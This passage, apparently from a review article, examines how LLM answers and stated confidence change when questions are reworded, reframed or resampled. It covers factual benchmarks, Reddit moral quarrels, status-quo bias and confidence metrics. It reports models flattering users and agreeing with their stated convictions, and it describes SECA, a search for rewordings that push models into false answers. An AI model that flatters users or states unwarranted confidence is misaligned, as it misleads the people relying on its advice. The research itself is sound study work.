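### Right on one wording, right on all

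A model's single accuracy figure lies between the share of questions it gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one.

| Model and benchmark | Right on every wording | Right on the original | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
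| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |

About a third of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording got a different grade in at least one other wording. For GPT-4o, the share was about 60%.

Faghih and colleagues interpret the last column as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct free-form answer by luck. This argument is convincing for an obscure name, but less so for a year within a narrow range, where a few varied guesses might include the right one. The gap between the columns also depends on the number of wordings, because adding a wording can only lower the first figure and raise the last.

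### Did the paraphrases keep their meaning?

If a paraphrase slightly changes a question's meaning, a different answer may be correct. Five people therefore checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgments agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

These figures are high, but small error rates add up over a set of paraphrases. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases had changed the meaning, independently of each other, the chance of at least one in a set of eight would be 1 − 0.924⁸, or about 47%. A single bad paraphrase is enough to give a set conflicting grades but will rarely change the majority, so the mismatch rate is the safer measure.

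The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but barely changed for GPT-3.5 Turbo (12.7% to 12.8%) or Llama-3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%). Paraphrases that changed the question's meaning thus seem to explain a good part of the stronger models' mismatches on this benchmark, but very few of those in the weaker models. Such paraphrases are probably a smaller problem on the two factual benchmarks, where agreement was already about 97% or 98%.

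### Larger models, reasoning and self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, each with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working at length before answering. Averaged over the four benchmarks, mismatch rates were lower for larger models and with reasoning turned on.

The average hides a difference between the two factual benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every model size, for example from 13.7% to 9.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model. On SimpleQA, it raised the rate in four of the six models, including the largest, where the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. This is likely because working through a question can expose a misconception but can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

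They also tried a remedy called self-paraphrasing. The prompt tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one final answer. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers this way. These are the results for four of the seven:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
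| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

All six models that improved also gave more wrong answers, and only GPT-4.1 had almost no increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about three more correct answers per 100 questions and 29 more wrong ones, because it stopped declining to answer. This is worse for users, since a wrong answer usually lacks the clear warning that "I don't know" provides.

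### Wording or chance?

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the wording stays the same, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. They took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether the research supported each one.

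ChatGPT was right all ten times on 66.3% of the hypotheses in mid-2024, using GPT-3.5, and on 72.9% in mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini. The remaining hypotheses include some that it got wrong every time, so their share overstates how many received inconsistent answers. For some hypotheses, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same, so an experiment that rewords questions with sampling on would mix these changes with the effects of wording. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by turning sampling off. The two kinds of instability may still have a common cause, such as the near-even split between two answers in the bridge example. In that case, asking the same question again with sampling on would reveal the instability about as well as rewording it.

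### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Faghih study are much less capable than today's best models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but added irrelevant text instead of rewording the questions. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and compared how often the model was right with and without them, using 20 answers in each condition.

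Let Δᵢ be the change in the chance of a correct answer to question i. Their instability score ignores the direction of each change:

Instability = (1 / N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another, average accuracy does not change, but instability is 40 points. Random sampling alone would produce some apparent instability, so that amount was estimated and subtracted.

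GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, and its instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points. In the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by around 50 points in the worst tenth on three of the four benchmarks. Newer models can therefore be much more stable than others of similar age, but gains on some questions still offset losses on others.

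Rewording affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a user cannot use one model's failures to predict which questions rewording will affect in another.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much the added text would change its performance. They measured uncertainty by how much correctness varied between repeated answers, not by the model's stated confidence. Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.66 with the size of the change, but this fell to a modest 0.21 when they measured the two quantities on separate answers to remove shared noise. It had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, so it gives little help in deciding whether to trust the answer given with the added text or the one given without it.

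### Wordings that favour an answer

Some wordings push a model toward one answer. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) studied this in yes/no questions in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, or added a milder or stronger phrase that invites agreement.

The question "Is 91 a prime number?" can be reworded to invite agreement ("91 is a prime number, isn't it?") or to use an antonym ("Is 91 a composite number?"). The antonym changes the correct answer from no to yes, so a model that says yes to both the original question and the antonym version contradicts itself.

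Many models answered yes more often when the question invited agreement, and antonyms were particularly likely to cause inconsistency. Some of these tendencies were present before post-training, which did not fully remove them. Only replacing words with synonyms is pure rewording by the definitions used so far. An invitation to agree is closer to a reframing because it reveals the answer the user expects.

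The Washington State University study found a similar tendency without any leading phrase. In 2025, ChatGPT correctly rejected only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT's tendency to confirm the statement it is given, according to The Brighter Side of News.

SECA, a method that Liang and five colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, generates natural rewordings of a question and looks for one that makes the model answer falsely. It found one in many cases, for both open and commercial models, and a slightly longer or more detailed version of the question was often enough. Many questions that a model normally answers correctly therefore have rewordings that cause errors, but because SECA searches for these errors, its results don't show how often a user would come across one by accident.

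### Agreement as a measure of confidence

If a model's answers change more often when it is wrong, agreement between its answers can serve as a measure of confidence. The results of Faghih and colleagues give this idea some support. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades on 54% of the questions it had not answered correctly in the original wording, and on 23% of those it had. The difference was much smaller on SimpleQA (42% against 34%), though comparing the answers themselves might have separated the two groups better than comparing grades.

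Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, developed a related measure called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. They did not reword the question, because they were concerned that paraphrases written by a model can change its meaning. They added a neutral sentence before it instead. For the bridge question, such a sentence might be "Many towns have more than one bridge." The procedure is as follows:

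1. Ask the original question 30 times with random sampling on.
2. Have a language model write short sentences on the same topic that neither support nor contradict any answer, and discard those that are too similar to each other.
3. Place these sentences before the question, one at a time, and collect another 30 answers.
4. Use a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing.
5. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two groups.

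Let pₐ be the share of the original group that gives answer a, and qₐ the share of the group with added sentences. For short answers, apart from a small correction for sample size, the score is

C3 = 1 − ½ × Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

If 90% of the original answers are 1912 and 10% are 1913, and the answers split evenly after the sentences are added, C3 is 1 − ½ × (0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.84. If every answer changes from 1912 to 1913, C3 is 0.

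This formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that splits evenly between 1912 and 1913 in both groups, because the added sentences did not change that split, even though the model is plainly unsure. Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler version that avoids this problem by measuring the chance that an answer from one group matches an answer from the other. The evenly split model scores 0.5 on this version. On SimpleQA, the simpler version did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.813 against 0.823 for the original formula.

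The study compared C3 with three other measures: verbal confidence from 0 to 100, agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, and agreement between answers to paraphrases. It tested 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. A model counted as right on a question if it answered correctly at least half the time. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, averaged over the models in every column but the last.

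| Measure | SimpleQA | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP (arithmetic) | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.490 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.456 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.634 | 0.841 | 0.752 |
| Agreement on the same prompt | 0.792 | 0.643 | 0.861 | 0.762 |
| C3 | 0.823 | 0.722 | 0.917 | 0.742 |

Verbal confidence was no better than guessing on SimpleQA, while all three measures based on comparing answers were informative. C3 had the best average, but repeating the question worked slightly better for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

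The paraphrase figures need independent confirmation. On SVAMP, the AUROC for agreement across paraphrases is exactly 0.020 lower than the AUROC for agreement across repeats of the same prompt, for all 16 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, so the table does not establish whether rewording a question is a better or worse test than repeating it.

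Wu and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to collect both verbal confidence and answers to several wordings of the same question. However, they compare each measure only with accuracy, so their results do not show whether verbal confidence was lower on the questions whose answers changed.

### Why studies disagree about agreement

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement among sampled answers also outperformed verbal confidence. Agreement had about twice the resolution, meaning that it better separated questions by their chance of being answered correctly. It also had the best Brier score of the three kinds of signal tested.

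Results from smaller studies are less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the signals on 50 very hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for verbal confidence. But verbal confidence did better on a measure that tracks the error rate as answers are added from highest-rated to lowest, scoring 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement (lower is better).

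Both results can be true of the same answers. The second test gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and when answers are ranked by agreement, a wrong answer that the model repeats every time ranks as high as any correct one. With only 50 questions, the differences could also be due to chance. The verbal score was an average of ten separate ratings, whereas a user would normally see only one.

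How agreement compares with verbal confidence also depends on the questions and models tested. In the trivia test described earlier, verbal confidence was already very informative, which left little room for agreement to do better. In Wu and colleagues' test, verbal confidence contained almost no information, so almost any useful signal would have beaten it. The method of measuring confidence also matters, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* showed for verbal and token-level confidence. No single one of these studies establishes that agreement is always better than verbal confidence.

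### Stable answers that are false

Some errors persist however the question is reworded. To estimate how many, Kim and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and tried paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, at least one of these variations produced the correct answer for 62% of the errors. For 36%, none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty. For the remaining 2%, it was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. The 36% is an upper limit, since another paraphrase might have produced a correct answer. It also includes cases where the model gave several different wrong answers, which comparing its answers could detect.

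Rewording rarely corrected even the correctable errors. For the typical question in that group, 17% of the 30 paraphrases gave the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A user who tried three or four wordings could easily get only wrong answers, and a majority vote would usually be wrong too.

When Kim and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors where the model was wrong on every variation and never hedged fell from 36% to 4%. The share with some expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A question counted toward the second share if even one reply among all its variations expressed doubt, so the models did not become reliably cautious. But when the prompt allowed it, they could express doubt on most of the questions where they had always sounded sure.

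### The cost of asking many times

Verbal confidence needs little more than a single reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists its compute as 1×, and that of agreement among k samples as k×. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, agreement did better but used about ten times the compute of a single answer. C3 as tested needs 60 answers per question, plus the added sentences and the comparisons between answers. Wu and colleagues found that their estimates settled after about 20 answers per condition, so a version with somewhat fewer answers is possible.

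Testing ten wordings can still fail to reveal an unstable answer. If a model gives a different answer to one wording in ten, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten randomly chosen wordings will produce it. For the bridge question, where seven wordings give 1912 and three give 1913, a user who tries two of the ten has a 47% chance of seeing both answers. Asking again in a fresh conversation is worth doing when the answer matters, but two matching replies are weak evidence that the answer is stable and even weaker evidence that it is true.

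## Experiments that reframe moral questions and requests for advice

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as who was to blame for a quarrel or whether a city should adopt a policy, have no known right answer. Researchers study these questions by changing the framing, such as who tells the story, what the user seems to believe, or which option is already in place. Most of these studies record whether the model's verdict changes, but few record any sign of its confidence.

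### Confidence without an answer key

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need an answer key, and a question about who was wrong in a quarrel doesn't have one. A researcher could make a substitute key, for example by counting a verdict as right when most human readers agree with it. A stated confidence of 80% would then be a prediction that most readers would agree, which is not quite what someone who asks "Was I wrong?" wants to know.

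Confidence could instead be a claim about stability, so that 80% means the model would give the same verdict for eight in ten fair presentations of the case. Anyone can check this without knowing who was to blame, but a model with a fixed prejudice would also pass the check.

Coherence can also be checked without an answer key. Suppose two flatmates each describe the same quarrel, and a chatbot tells each of them, with 90% confidence, that only the other was at fault. As with the bridge, the answers exclude each other, so average confidence above 50% is too high whichever verdict is better. The betting argument from the bridge example doesn't work here, because nobody can settle the bet. But the practical conflict remains, since each flatmate now has firm support for waiting for the other to apologise. Someone who thinks the quarrel has no single right verdict has even more reason to object,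 because then neither verdict deserved 90%.

### Almost 3,000 quarrels from Reddit

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed, and then explain the verdict in one paragraph.

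Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post:

- Three surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Two "point-of-view" versions removed the forum's slang. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?"
- Six persuasion versions added a remark for or against the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

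On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system message (where developers put standing instructions), or gave no instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The first row gives the share of unaltered posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

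| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| System message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
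| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as little more than chance. The first row counts a post if any of its three runs disagreed, which happens more often than a single new run differing from the usual verdict, so it overstates how much change to expect by chance.

The point-of-view versions had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the unaltered posts, yet it changed its verdict on 17% of the point-of-view versions. Asking the same question again would not reveal most of these changes. Of all the verdict changes caused by altered posts, 58% switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

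The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others because they come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts, which gave extra weight to verdicts that change easily. The comparison therefore does not firmly support Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that the instructions matter more than how the story is told. The 55% figure is also uncertain because, without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice and GPT-4.1 mini had to infer a verdict from it. In a validation sample, it found no verdict in 40% of replies, while two human readers found none in 15% to 19%.

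### Why point of view mattered most

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the models treat the narrator's voice as a clue to the social situation. A chatty confession and a neutral report can contain the same facts but resemble very different parts of the training data. The point-of-view versions tended to shift verdicts from blaming one person to blaming everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the narrator's voice.

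The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person versions kept the same point of view. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" ("AITA" is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole?") First-person versions still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person versions.

The instructions also changed, from using the forum's own labels, such as "Not the Asshole", for the original posts to having the model judge whether the author was "in the wrong" for the first-person versions. Much of the effect may therefore come from the missing slang and the new labels, but either way the verdict depended on something other than the quarrel.

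### Did anything warn the user?

The study did not ask for verbal confidence, but it measured several things that might have served as a warning. One was disagreement between repeated runs. Each model judged 200 of the original posts 15 times, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all 15 runs give the same verdict and 1 if they are spread evenly over all five. If ten runs give one verdict and five give another, the result is about 0.40.

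When a model's answers to a post had higher entropy across repeated runs, altering the post flipped the answer more often. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. The correlation between entropy and flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek (the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). Repeated runs can therefore give some warning that an answer may flip, but a user who asks only once doesn't get that warning.

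Users can see hedging, so it could warn them that an answer might change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" in each explanation, subtracted tentative ones such as "perhaps", and divided by length. The third-person versions, which caused the most flips, also had the largest shift towards confident language, when a warning would require more hedging. The shift was only 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in 1,200, which is too small to notice in a single paragraph. The instructions could also have caused it, since those for the first-person versions asked for "a clear judgment" and those for the original posts did not.

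These averages compare one kind of alteration with another. They don't separate posts whose verdicts changed from posts whose verdicts stayed the same, so they don't show whether the models hedged more on the posts with unstable verdicts.

The verdict itself was more informative. Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for verdicts blaming the narrator and 8.9% for those blaming the other party. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, which conflict with the reported overall flip rate of 12.4% for altered posts. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the four rates imply an overall rate of at least 18%.

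In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one, but all three switched to blaming him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question.

A model can be certain that nobody did anything wrong, so the answer "No one at fault" does not express doubt. Still, a user who knew these figures could take that answer as a reason to reword the question and ask again.

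Signs of doubt were clearer in the written reasoning of three reasoning models, which judged cases under three instruction formats. When the models rechecked their conclusion under every format, their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. This resembles question-level tracking, but the rechecking occurs in the reasoning and may not appear in the final reply.

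### What the user believes and what is already in place

Users often state an opinion instead of asking a question. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to please the user rather than give balanced or critical advice. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics and had a language model turn each into ten statements. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" could become a plain claim, a belief ("I believe...") or a conviction ("I am convinced..."), either for or against al dente.

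GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions. Two models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while those to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale), and the score rose with the user's certainty.

Part of the gap between questions and statements is unsurprising, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The rise from claims to beliefs to convictions is better evidence that the user's confidence can affect the reply even when the subject stays the same, since all three take a side. Dubois and colleagues did not count contradictory verdicts or measure the models' own confidence.

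In the tea example, a claim of innocence made things worse for the narrator, which seems to conflict with the other study's finding. Across all the posts, self-justifying remarks raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. But this study recorded who got the blame for a quarrel, while the other scored the tone of replies to general opinions, and a model can flatter someone without changing its verdict.

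Dubois and colleagues also found that telling the model to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Having a separate model do the rephrasing reduced it further. In the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell*, the researchers advise users to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

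Another kind of reframing changes which option is already in place. Seth Wynes and two colleagues gave chatbots policy choices that set lower emissions against another value, such as protecting wildlife. The chatbots supported a policy 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 replies in total. In one scenario, a chatbot advised against requiring wind turbines to pause during bird migration, but advised keeping the pause when it was already the rule.

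The gap between 70% and 34% means that at least 36% of the matched pairs received different recommendations, if an unclear reply counts as a failure to support the policy. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the chatbots favoured the existing course whether it was good or bad for the climate. It also says they were 7.5 times more likely to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rate of support roughly doubled. The comparison covers only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots sounded less sure when their advice depended on the framing.

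### When a changed verdict is reasonable

A defender of the models could reply that a new presentation sometimes adds morally relevant information, and that the verdict should then change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied presentations that add such information in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". Depending on the dilemma, they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

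They estimated each model's probability of choosing the rule-breaking action from 60 replies per dilemma, and measured

shift = p(rule-breaking action | changed case) − p(rule-breaking action | original case)

Nearly all 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people moved the same way. They responded most to personal closeness (12.2 points) and least to spelled-out benefits (8.3 points), while the models on average responded most to the benefits. A flip in this experiment is not necessarily a fault, since a person might change their mind for the same reason.

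The models that followed the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's general firmness did not predict how much it shifted with context. This comparison covers whole models rather than individual dilemmas, and it measures firmness by repeated choices rather than stated confidence.

The defence also works for some of the earlier changes. If a narrator admits to having reacted the same way before, that is evidence about the narrator. People may have come to rely on an existing policy, which is some reason to keep it, though the prompts described the same trade-off either way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that retelling a story from another point of view can subtly change who seems responsible. But a user's conviction about pasta is very weak evidence that the user is right.

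Other changes add no relevant facts. The weather on the day of a quarrel, the position of the instructions and the order of the options have no bearing on who was to blame. Asking for the explanation before the verdict might improve the verdict by making the model work through the case, but it adds no facts either. If the verdict flips after one of these changes, one of the two verdicts deserved less confidence.

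The defence also does not apply to rewordings that swap "yes" and "no". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, language models tend to answer "no" to moral questions, even when a question is reworded so that the same advice would require a "yes". A model that answered "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" would give the user contradictory advice.

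### Training a model to be decisive

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested one way of training a model to be more consistent, which might stop it from giving contradictory verdicts. They had a small Gemma model write eight competing arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it chose. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

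| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row is an improvement, because the order of the options should not matter. But the model, like the chatbot that supported both flatmates, still sided with the narrator about as often as before. It also hedged much less, so users got fewer warnings about verdicts that depended just as much on who was telling the story.

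The model scored its own hedging and acceptance of framing, which could have biased those two scores. When a larger Gemma model rescored the same replies, hedging still fell, by 10.6 points, and acceptance of framing still rose, by 4.3 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts starts from the user's premises because that is easiest, but they did not test this. They trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once.

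They also put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. Verdicts then changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and hedged advice fell to 0.1%. The model sided with the narrator less often, at 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, far more than either the untrained model without examples or the trained model. A developer who tested only option order would have rated this version the most reliable.

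## Experiments that record confidence when the answer changes

Most of the experiments described so far recorded either how often answers changed or how confident the model sounded. Fewer recorded both, and few of those reworded the question. In those that didn't, some researchers drew several answers from one prompt, and others argued with the model until its answer changed. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about reworded questions, and the evidence is stronger for some designs than for others.

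### Three scores that need no answer key

Xia and colleagues turned their criteria of robustness, stability and sensitivity into scores. For robustness, they put each question to a model with ten versions of the instructions. They keep the versions that produce the same answer as the default one, and calculate the standard deviation (SD) of the confidences, which measures how far they spread around their average. Over N questions,

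Robustness = 1 − (1 / N) × Σᵢ SD(confidences in the same answer under different instructions)

For stability, they use one prompt and draw ten answers with random sampling on. They sort the answers by meaning and look at the largest group:

Stability = 1 − (1 / N) × Σᵢ SD(confidences within the largest group)

A score of 1 on either measure means that confidence never moved while the answer stayed the same. Sensitivity compares the largest group L with the smallest group S. If D(A, B) is the average absolute difference between a confidence from group A and a confidence from group B, then

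Sensitivity = (1 / N) × Σᵢ | D(Lᵢ, Sᵢ) − D(Lᵢ, Lᵢ) |

The subtraction allows for the spread that exists even among answers with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers the bridge question ten times, with seven replies of 1912 and three of 1913. Its sensitivity on that question depends on the confidences as follows:

| Confidence in 1912 | Confidence in 1913 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
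| 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.40 |

The model in the second row gets the lowest possible score, even though 55% confidence is a useful warning that the answer is unreliable. The models in the last two rows get equal scores, even though one is more confident in the answer it gives less often.

### An estimator that never looks at the answer

To show that calibration scores can miss this problem, Xia and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 artificial questions. Each question has a random difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each of its ten answers is correct with probability 1 − d. Four artificial estimators then assign the confidence:

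- The oracle gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.
- The difficulty estimator gives 1 − d to all ten answers, right or wrong.
- The average estimator gives 0.5 to every answer to every question.
- The random estimator gives 1 with probability 1 − d and otherwise 0, whatever the answer is.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
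| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The difficulty estimator has almost perfect calibration and a high AUROC of 0.83, but its scores don't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The AUROC is high because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong answers are to hard ones, so difficulty alone is enough to rank a right answer above a wrong one in five out of six pairs.

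The difficulty estimator ignores the answer but tracks differences between questions very well. It gives about 0.5 to questions where the answers split evenly and close to 1 to questions where nearly all of them are right. Xia and colleagues' conclusion that confidence that ignores the answer is uninformative in practice is therefore too strong for this estimator, although it is true of the average estimator. A sensitivity of zero is evidence only against answer-level tracking, not against question-level tracking.

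### Verbal confidence hardly depends on the answer

Xia and colleagues then tested ten ways of estimating confidence in 11 real models: GPT-4o and models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Those of known size had 7 to 123 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning, and two people checked a sample of the groupings and approved about 97% of the sample.

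The table gives the average sensitivity of four of the ten methods. Sequence likelihood combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from a small classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

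| Method | SciQ | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| P(IK) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

P(IK) scores zero because it is estimated before the model answers, so it cannot depend on the answer. Verbal confidence, which the model gives after answering, scores only slightly higher. When a model gave two different answers to the same question, its stated confidence typically differed by only a few percentage points more than when it gave two versions of the same answer.

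Verbal confidence scored at least 0.98 for both robustness and stability on all four datasets, but a model that always states 95% would score 1 on both. On PopQA, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.61, so the models usually stated high confidence and their answers were usually wrong.

Xia and colleagues separated the questions where the two answers were equally correct (usually because both were wrong) from those where only one was right. If confidence reflected truth, it should differ more between the two answers in the second group. Sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347 for P(True), but only from 0.084 to 0.089 for verbal confidence, which is the number a user would read.

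The models' probabilities therefore contained some information about which answer was better that their stated confidence did not reflect. GPT-4o did a little better than the average, with a sensitivity of 0.109 for verbal confidence and 0.216 for sequence likelihood. Verbal confidence was not consistently more sensitive in larger models. All the models tested are well behind the current frontier. Some newer models give better verbal confidence on ordinary calibration tests, and theirs may also be more sensitive, but this study did not test them.

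### The flips that the scores leave out

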